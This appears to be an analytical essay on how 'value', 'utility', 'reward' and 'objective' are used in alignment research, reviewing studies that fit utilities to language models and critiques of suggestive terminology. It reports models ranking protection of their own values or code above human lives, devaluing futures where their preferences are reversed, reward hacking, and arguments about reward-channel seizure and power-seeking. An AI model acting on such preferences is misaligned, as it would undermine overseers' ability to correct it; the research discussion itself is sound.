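The preference for Q at equal numbers is the same in every row, but the exchange rate ranges from 3 to 100. An extreme rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favors one country, or that its answers depend only weakly on how many people it would save.

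If the slopes differ between countries, the rate depends on the number of lives. With a slope of 0.4 for Q instead of 0.5, one life in Q still matches ten in P, but 100 lives in Q match only about 400 in P.

The calculation also assumes that the logarithmic curve is right. Mazeika and colleagues report that it usually fits very well, and they exclude goods for which it doesn't. The calculation further assumes that the model's answers reflect only how much it values the lives, which is harder to check. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model compares an outcome with a background it takes for granted, so a model that believes cancer has been cured may give a low utility to news of a cure. Similarly, a low utility for saving American lives might partly reflect a guess that those patients would have survived anyway.

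### Do the numbers survive a change of format?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that such answers reveal anything stable. They asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

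Khan and colleagues also reran the comparison of countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, it ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of the 11 countries. They conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to the question format.

The result has two plausible explanations. GPT-4o may have no preference about nationality, in which case the forced-choice format records how it breaks ties. Or it may have learned that the neutral answer is the acceptable one, but still favor some countries when it can't give that answer. Mazeika and colleagues meant the second when they wrote that a model may deny such a preference "if asked outright".

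A pure tie-breaker also couldn't produce an exchange rate of ten, because it would stop affecting the choice as soon as one side had more lives. Khan and colleagues point out that they averaged ratings and did not derive exchange rates, so they haven't refuted that number, but they have shown that we can't describe it as GPT-4o's valuation of lives without mentioning the format.

In their published checks, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabeled the options, and put the question after a long software task. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, but none of the checks added a neutral option.

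In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between outcomes while doing different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Across five models and 50 outcomes, the broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI system's own values or code above preventing one death there when it was helping with a school essay. It did not do so for any region when it was helping with a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

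Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. Their exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities when "no change" has a utility of 0, which is a different quantity from the ten-to-one rate for lives. Such a ratio is unstable when the utility in the denominator is near zero. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and another falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20, although little has changed. We therefore can't infer from the factor of 2.47 how far the rate for lives would move.

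Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's own preferences shift or only its guess about what the user wants to write. The same doubt applies to the original experiment, in which Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as particular American politicians and fitted utilities to those answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Fitting utilities to the answers given as Trump doesn't show that the model holds Trump's values. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) likewise fits separate utilities to the usual assistant and to six other characters played by one model. A good fit shows that the answers follow a ranking, but we need other evidence to say whose ranking it is.

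Models that choose consistently between two options may still be inconsistent when they estimate amounts of money. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another, $100 should compensate them for taking the second instead of the first. The models' figures departed so far from this rule that no single utility function could summarize them. The models were judging a person's preferences rather than stating their own, so the results don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues.

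### Do fitted utilities predict what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected *stated* preferences, in which a model names an option but its choice has no consequences. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities aren't just a product of asking models to choose between A and B, although the open-ended answers are also stated preferences.

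Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models and predicted 94.4 percent of the left-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. In one version of the prompt the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts without knowing which prompt had produced which.

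| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when urged to make an effort, and the judges noticed, so the null result isn't explained by the models' inability to improve or the judges' inability to tell. The result held when the gaps in utility were larger and when the models could reason before writing. Even with a promise to save 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than in a competition with nothing at stake.

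Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". That conclusion is too broad for an experiment on the quality of writing. A model's effort might depend on its instructions even if its choices between actions depend on outcomes. Quality did fall when the promised outcome was harmful, so the outcome had some effect, although the cause may be a trained aversion to helping with harm. Zhou and Ackerman also caution that other settings, and the most advanced models, might give different results.

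In a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their pattern of refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This may be because giving advice, like answering the questions used to measure preferences, involves picking between options, whereas writing a good essay doesn't.

Evidence from games is more mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to a model's answers to predict its choices in the last round of a game, when the model has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself. Errors about the other player's payoff and the environment varied in size with the game and the model.

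Another approach is to have models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they pick, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did with 20 models. The models shared similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. These results are better evidence about what models do when they can choose their work, but they don't show that a model would go out of its way to get the work it prefers.

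### Four things called "value"

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to assign beds. Four different statements about it could use the word "value".

| Meaning | Example | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value function | From tonight's arrangement of beds, the expected return is 0.8 | Run the policy many times and average the returns |
| What people care about | Patients want to recover and to be treated fairly | Ask people, observe them, and argue about ethics |
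| What a model says it prefers | The system answers that it would rather save two patients than one | Repeat the question in many formats |
| What a model steers toward | When one way of freeing a bed fails, the system finds another | Change the circumstances and see which results it keeps producing |

"Human values" normally means what people care about. "Value alignment" usually means making a system steer toward things that fit what people care about. "A model's values" can mean either what the model says it prefers or what it steers toward, and Mazeika and colleagues use both meanings. They say they use "utility" in its technical sense, and on that basis claim that models have values "in a decision-theoretic sense". This claim is about the consistency of the models' answers. But they also summarize their finding as "AIs are acquiring their own goals and values", which is a claim about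 what models steer toward.

One experiment links stated preferences to value functions. It used situations such as Bob working hard for a promotion, with a 70 percent chance of getting it and a 30 percent chance of burning out. If he doesn't work hard, his chance of promotion is 20 percent. With a reward of 1 for promotion and 0 for burnout, the value of working hard is 0.7 and the value of not doing so is 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic.

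Mazeika and colleagues think this suggests that goal-directed planning is emerging. The result does show that the models' answers reflect likely consequences. But someone who had read career advice could rank Bob's options the same way without planning, so the experiment doesn't establish which outcomes the models act to bring about.

### From fitted utilities to safety

Fitted utilities are good evidence of how a model will make further choices of the same kind. If a company lets a model choose which of two patients or job applicants gets priority, a bias in its choices can harm people whether or not the model wants anything. The company should test the model on the actual task, since Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings differ between tasks.

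Developers can also change these choices through training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. This shows that training can control a model's answers, but not whether it also changes what the model does over a long task.

Inferring that a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest requires much more evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models give lower utilities to futures in which their strong preferences have been reversed, but they add that this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist such changes. To find out, researchers would have to give a model a realistic chance to interfere with its retraining and check whether its fitted utilities predict when it interferes.

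Zhou and Ackerman's null result also doesn't show that models are safe. They are right to suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern", but a model may steer toward something that none of the 500 outcomes describes, such as a high score from its grader. Ranking those outcomes might not have revealed the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found.

### Do the technical words carry moral claims?

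Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning "smuggles in" hedonistic act utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. She reasons that a learning agent treats reward as a sign of what is good now and uses a value function to judge what will be good later, much as a utilitarian uses pleasure to judge acts. She quotes Sutton and Barto's statement that agents choose actions "based on value judgments", and takes these to be judgments about which actions have "worth".

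The same passage defines values as predictions of reward, which imply nothing about worth; even a program rewarded for losing at chess has a value function. Reward also need not represent pleasure, and a return measures the reward of only one system, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. Roff also claims that such an AI will inevitably seek more and more reward. This infers a motive from training, an inference that Turner and Mikulik criticized.

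Part of her charge is right, but it applies to the formula more than to the words. Suppose a designer tries to encode an ethics of duty by giving a reward of −1 for every broken promise and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, a system that maximizes return will break one promise now to avoid breaking two later, which someone who considers promise-breaking forbidden would refuse to do. Mazeika and colleagues concede that utilities, similarly, can express absolute prohibitions only with awkward devices such as infinite numbers. Anyone who chooses to maximize a sum accepts that gains can make up for losses, whatever they call the sum.

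*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) is a good test of whether loose use of these words is harmful in itself. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues write of inferring a person's "values (reward function)" and state openly that they use rewards as a proxy for values. They use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward function that best explains someone's behavior.

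In Rane and colleagues' example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the way concludes that she prefers the restaurant. The researchers propose inferring her preferences and her understanding of the map jointly. In simulated mazes, this method found the right preference even when the traveler had reached the preferred goal in only one of three attempts, while the standard method assigned high confidence to the wrong one. The judgments of 100 people who watched the same routes were closer to the new method's than to the standard method's.

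This result still holds if we replace "values" with "the reward function that explains Alice's route". It doesn't involve hedonism or a sum over different people. But the substitution limits what the result shows about value alignment in the broad sense, because a preference for one coffee shop is only a small part of what Alice cares about. She might also think she should drink less coffee, and no route to a coffee shop would reveal that. The inferred reward function is enough for an assistant that fetches her coffee, but a city planner deciding whether to demolish the bakery would also have to weigh her interests against her neighbors', and one person's reward function contains no information about how to do that.

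## Which distinctions change a conclusion, and how can a sentence be checked?

Rane and colleagues could call Alice's reward function her "values" without harm, because their result doesn't depend on the word. Other arguments fail when we replace the word they rely on. The worry that a name can take the place of an argument goes back at least to *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). In it, McDermott warned AI researchers against naming the parts of a program after what they hoped the parts would do. He called such names *wishful mnemonics*.

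McDermott's main example is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. Until someone shows that the loop understands anything, he wrote, the name is "merely begging the question". He suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding. If the researcher's theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network, NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER would also be an acceptable name. McDermott accepted naming code by its purpose when programmers already know how to achieve that purpose, but objected when nobody yet knows whether the code achieves it.

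*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects later examples, two of them about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's first champion Go program. David Silver, who led the research, said of one match that only toward the end "AlphaGo thought it would win". We can translate this without loss into the claim that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was high only toward the end. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, said that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players", which doesn't translate as well. That was DeepMind's goal, whereas the program's search favors moves that it predicts will win the current game, whoever the opponent is.

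Turner applied McDermott's warning to alignment in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). The terms he questions include "reward", which suggests something attractive to the system, and "agent", "objective", "optimal", "utility" and "value function". *Danger of suggestive terminology*, the version on his website, gives a subtler example. The phrase "discount rate" suggests that the number the training algorithm applies to later rewards will also become a discount in the network's own planning.

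Turner also wrote that "subtle word games" account for a large part of the argument that AI poses a risk of accidents. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, agreed that the terms are misleading but replied that this is little evidence that the argument depends on them. They disagreed about Ajeya Cotra's essay on how training could lead to an AI takeover. Turner thought her predictions depended heavily on the word "reward". Greenblatt answered that she could replace it with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still hold. Replacing the word is the right kind of check, but it only works if someone rewrites the argument line by line and looks for a step that no longer follows.

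### New words for old ones

Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "reinforcement" or "cognition-updater", which both avoid implying that a system enjoys its reward. But these terms can also mislead, because a reward of 1 makes an action less likely when the baseline is 2, and causes no update when the baseline is 1. Turner also used the phrase "antecedent-computation reinforcer", but it assumes a claim about earlier computations that he later withdrew, so the name is no longer suitable.

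Turner suggests replacing "optimal" with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", but the two terms mean different things. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. It has equilibrated if further updates no longer change it, which can happen to a mediocre policy. The early power-seeking theorems are about optimal policies, so making this replacement in them would turn proved results into unproved claims.

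In the comments on Turner's essay, one person pointed out that researchers already say "converged" for a policy that has stopped changing. Another disliked that word too, because it seems to imply that training was bound to reach the optimal policy. A third replied that it doesn't imply this in mathematics. For example, Newton's method for solving equations can converge on different solutions depending on where it starts. The objector agreed, so even a word with an exact definition can mislead someone who works with it.

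Turner's best proposal may be to call trained networks "policies", a standard and neutral term, as he recommends in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*. He wants to know which kinds of training produce systems that act like agents, and calling every trained network an agent assumes the answer. A commenter noted, though, that "policy" gets confusing when a system searches ahead through possible moves. The whole system is a policy by definition, because it turns observations into actions, but one of its parts is already called the "policy network". The commenter thought that neither avoiding "agent" nor constantly reminding people what it doesn't imply was a great option.

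### Separate names for separate targets

A simpler remedy is to keep the familiar words and specify whose target is meant. One alignment researcher avoids the phrase "the agent's optimization target" and speaks of the algorithm's target or the policy's target. Reward can then be the algorithm's target without being the policy's. This requires no new theory of learning, and it removes the ambiguity in the title of Turner's 2022 essay, which seems to allow for only one target.

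Another proposal distinguishes *target states*, the situations a system tries to bring about, from *success metrics*, the numbers it uses to represent how good a situation is. Eating an ice cream is a target state, and the brain signal it causes supplies the success metric. On this view, Turner is right that systems don't usually learn to pursue reward as such, but reward is still an optimization target as a success metric. The main argument is that systems that never stop learning have to weigh their current targets against the chance of discovering better ones, and they seem to need a common scale to do this.

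This works for animals and planners, but the old ambiguity returns when we apply it to a language model. A policy-gradient algorithm uses the reward, but the network it trains may never represent that reward. We can say that "the system" uses reward as its success metric only if we again treat the algorithm and the network as one system.

In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals are observations of value, not value itself. In the standard formalism, the system both learns from reward and aims at it. In his version, a hidden quantity sets the target and rewards are evidence about that quantity. Someone who wants a donut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although no new reward has arrived. The example is a good reason to separate reward from motivation in people. But he calls the hidden quantity "basic value" and defines it as a number that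 regulates motivation in proportion to its size, which gives "value" another technical meaning.

### A slogan with two meanings

Mikulik's title "Utility ≠ Reward" shows how a short name can make a useful distinction ambiguous. He meant that a trained system's goal can differ from the reward used to train it. A reader commented that the same words were already used to distinguish agents that maximize a reward signal from agents that maximize a utility function over what happens in the world, as in Dewey's 2011 proposal.

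Mikulik replied that this was "an unfortunate confusion" and that he hadn't known about the technical use. He had chosen "utility" and "reward" because they were friendlier than "mesa-objective" and "base objective". He offered to add a footnote but didn't want to rewrite the essay, partly because he thought the two distinctions were similar.

A commenter then showed, with rats as one example, that "utility ≠ reward" can be true in one sense and false in the other. Evolution selected rats for replication, but a wireheading rat presses a lever to send current into its brain. The rat's "utility" therefore differs from the "reward" that shaped it, which is Mikulik's sense, but in the other sense the rat is a reward maximizer because it works for a signal. So the slogan in Mikulik's sense doesn't support the claim that a trained system won't tamper with its reward. A system whose learned goal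 differs from its training reward may still have learned to pursue some other signal, and may tamper with that.

Mikulik's collaborator Hubinger recalled that they preferred "mesa-optimizer" because "inner optimizer" had made readers imagine several competing subsystems inside one network. But some readers took "mesa-optimizer" to mean one very specific kind of failure. More than a year later, Mikulik wrote that he would probably have chosen "learned goal-directedness" instead.

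### Shah's two requirements

If an argument about AI risk relies on a system's "objective", Rohin Shah wants a definition of the word that is both *probable* and *predictive*. A definition is probable if we can be confident that future systems will have an objective in that sense, and predictive if knowing the objective would let us predict what the system does in new situations. He considered the obvious definitions and found none that meets both requirements.

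| What "objective" refers to | Probable? | Predictive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| A function that fits the system's behavior in training | Yes | No |
| Any function that fits its behavior everywhere, however contrived | Yes | No |
| A simple function that fits its behavior everywhere | No | Yes |
| The measure that guides an explicit search inside the network | No | Yes |

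The agent that ran past the coin had a reward function about coins, so predicting its behavior from that function gives the wrong answer. Defining its goal by its behavior in training gives no prediction, because both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit that behavior. We can contrive a function that fits whatever the agent does next, but only after we have seen it. If we had known that the network searched for routes to the end of the level, we could have predicted the result, but nobody could assume in advance that it did.

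Shah recommends dropping the word in such arguments and saying what the system did in training, what one expects it to do in some new situation, and why. "The robot's objective is reward" would become "In training the robot put trash in the bin; if it can reach the reward button, I expect it to press it, because …". The writer then has to give the reason. Krakovna and Kramar tried to show that power-seeking is both probable and predictive for trained agents, and their assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random is an attempt to give such a reason.

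One critic objected that Shah's reasoning would also forbid us to say that people have goals, which would be absurd. Shah answered that with people we can draw on long experience and introspection, and that we add the necessary qualifications without noticing. Nobody who hears that Bob is trying to win at chess expects him to turn the universe into a chess computer. In arguments about AI, writers often want "objective" to support conclusions of roughly that kind, so the ordinary meaning isn't enough. But Shah's answer depends on how little experience we have with AI systems, and a long enough record of their behavior may make it as useful to talk about their goals as about Bob's.

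### Five questions about a number

A suspect sentence usually mentions a number, or something that stands for one, such as "reward" or "utility". We can ask five questions about it:

1. What is the number attached to? A reward belongs to a step, a return to a run, a value to a state under some policy, and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to an outcome.
2. What changes leave its meaning intact? If we can add 10 to every score without changing anything, a score above zero doesn't mean "good".
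3. Does it act in training, in deployment or in both?
4. Does it describe behavior, or help to cause it?
5. Whose preferences does it represent, if anyone's?

If the answers change between the premise and the conclusion, a word has changed meaning. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs another premise, supported by evidence.

**"A trained agent maximizes reward, so it will seize its reward channel."** Asking the third question shows that the premise and the conclusion are about different things. The premise is true of the learning algorithm, which pushes expected return upward during training, but the conclusion is about what the policy does, perhaps long after training has ended. Asking the first question shows that "reward" also changes meaning, from what the reward function assigns for doing the task to a number in a wire or a memory location. AlphaZero, for example, picks moves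 for their expected result but has no plan to alter the record of the game.

To repair the argument, we need to know that the policy chooses actions based on the reward it predicts they will bring, that it counts a tampered signal as reward, and that it can gain control of the reward channel. The first condition is true of AIXI by definition but is a hypothesis about a trained network. The *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, treats it as a hypothesis, listing reward as one possible goal along with the goals that developers wrote down, the goals they intended, and distorted versions of both.

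**"The model reward-hacks, so it wants reward."** Often the number cited is a finished model's score on a test, so no reward was at stake. Even if the model cheated during training, "reward-hacks" describes its behavior, while "wants reward" names one possible cause. Habit or a wish to pass the test could also be the cause. The missing premise is that the cheating depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. To test this, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the task the same, as Højmark and colleagues did. Showing that the model wants reward for its own sake, rather than wanting to please a grader, would need a further test in which getting reward and pleasing the grader require different actions.

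**"The reward model encodes human values."** A reward model scores a response to a particular prompt. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score shows only how a response compares with others to the same prompt. The preferences belong to the people who made the comparisons, and as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out, those people may choose something only for what it leads to. Lambert's textbook more carefully describes human feedback as a way to get "an indirect metric for the target reward".

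The sentence would be true if the raters' choices reflected what the people affected care about, if the fitted formula matched how raters choose, and if the scores stayed accurate for outputs that nobody had compared. To establish all this, developers would have to check the scores against an independent measure, such as how patients fare after following the advice, because accuracy on more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't be enough. They would have to run this check on outputs from a policy trained on those scores. A weaker sentence, "the reward model predicts which response these raters will prefer", can be checked using only comparisons left out of the fitting.

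The argument "Capable agents have utility functions, so they seek power" depends on what "have utility functions" means. If it means only that some utility function fits the agent's behavior, the premise is true even of a robot wired to twitch. The conclusion requires a mechanism that steers the agent toward outcomes and includes gaining power among the ways to reach them. Researchers could look for such a mechanism by blocking a system's usual route to a result and seeing whether it finds another, and by checking whether it acquires resources its task doesn't call for.

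| Sentence | What gets swapped | Premise that would repair it | Evidence the premise needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trained agent maximizes reward, so it will seize its reward channel | The algorithm's target for the policy's, and success at the task for the signal that records it | The policy chooses actions for predicted reward, counts a tampered signal as reward and can control it | Choices between task and reward when the two conflict, with a real opportunity to influence the signal |
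| The model reward-hacks, so it wants reward | A kind of behavior for one of its possible causes | The cheating depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards | Changes in behavior when only those beliefs change |
| The reward model encodes human values | Some raters' comparisons for what people care about | The choices reflect what the people affected care about, and the scores hold for new outputs | An independent measure of what is good for those people, applied to outputs of the trained policy |
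| Capable agents have utility functions, so they seek power | A description of behavior for a mechanism that produces it | The system steers toward outcomes that power would help it reach, and considers ways to get power | New routes to the same result when the old one is blocked, and resources taken beyond the needs of the task |

The same questions apply to reassuring claims. In "A deployed model receives no reward, so it can't be seeking reward", the premise is about what reaches the network, but the conclusion is about what the network represents. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can represent a grader that isn't there and act on that representation. The argument "nearly any behavior fits some utility function, so talk of AI goals is empty" also fails. Describing behavior with a utility function proves little about the mechanism behind it, but that doesn't mean there is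 no mechanism.

The questions can't reveal a false premise. An argument can use every word consistently and still rest on a mistaken guess about how networks generalize.

### Distinctions that change nothing

Some differences in wording don't change any conclusion. It doesn't matter whether an engineer minimizes cost or maximizes reward, or whether we use "reward" or "return" for the single score a language model receives for a response. It also doesn't matter if one researcher calls reward an "objective" and a colleague refuses to, as long as both expect the same behavior.

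Some distinctions matter in one argument but not in another. Ranking actions by action-value or by advantage gives the same best action in a given state, but summing these quantities over many steps can rank policies differently. Calling a return a "utility" is harmless only if the designer chose the rewards to rank whole runs and gambles between them. A distinction matters when the argument uses a quantity in a way that only one of the meanings permits, such as summing it, comparing it between prompts or carrying it over from training to deployment.

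### The case for shorthand

Many researchers think Turner worries too much about words. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* wrote that by "expectation" he means a weighted average over a probability distribution, not that a machine is looking forward to something, and that he would hate to add a caveat every time. He suggested criticizing arguments instead of word choice. If someone uses a loaded word to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic can replace the word with its definition and point to the step that fails. Until someone finds such a step, it is reasonable to assume that the speaker isn't confused.

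Long substitute phrases also make an argument harder to follow, because they take up working memory. Turner accepted that his substitute for "optimal" is impractical in conversation and said he had meant it for private thought. Other commenters recommended asking for a typical example. If someone says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world", the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and so uses every resource to make them. A skeptic can then ask why a system like today's would *want* shoes in that way, which is easier than arguing over a definition of optimization.

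Loose wording in specialists' papers often does no damage. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* warns of what happens when "the agent's reward differs from the designers' true utility". An economist might object to "true utility", and Turner to "agent". But the argument requires only that the function the designers wrote differs in some situations from the one they would have preferred. The paper then shows that a common safeguard, keeping a policy close to a trusted one, becomes unreliable when the developers have only a prediction of what the trusted policy would do. Renaming both functions would not change this result.

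To the defense that such terms are "simply shorthand", Mitchell replies that they can mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems. She gives examples rather than measurements, so we don't know how often this happens. One commenter on Turner's essay had seen the confusions mostly among newcomers and much less among senior researchers. That was an impression from conversations, and Turner himself had been confused despite his doctorate in the field.

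Shorthand such as "the agent maximizes reward" is safest when the formulas are on the same page and the conclusion is about the same object as the premises. The risk is greatest in a summary for readers outside the field, who don't see the equation that shows which part of the system does the maximizing.
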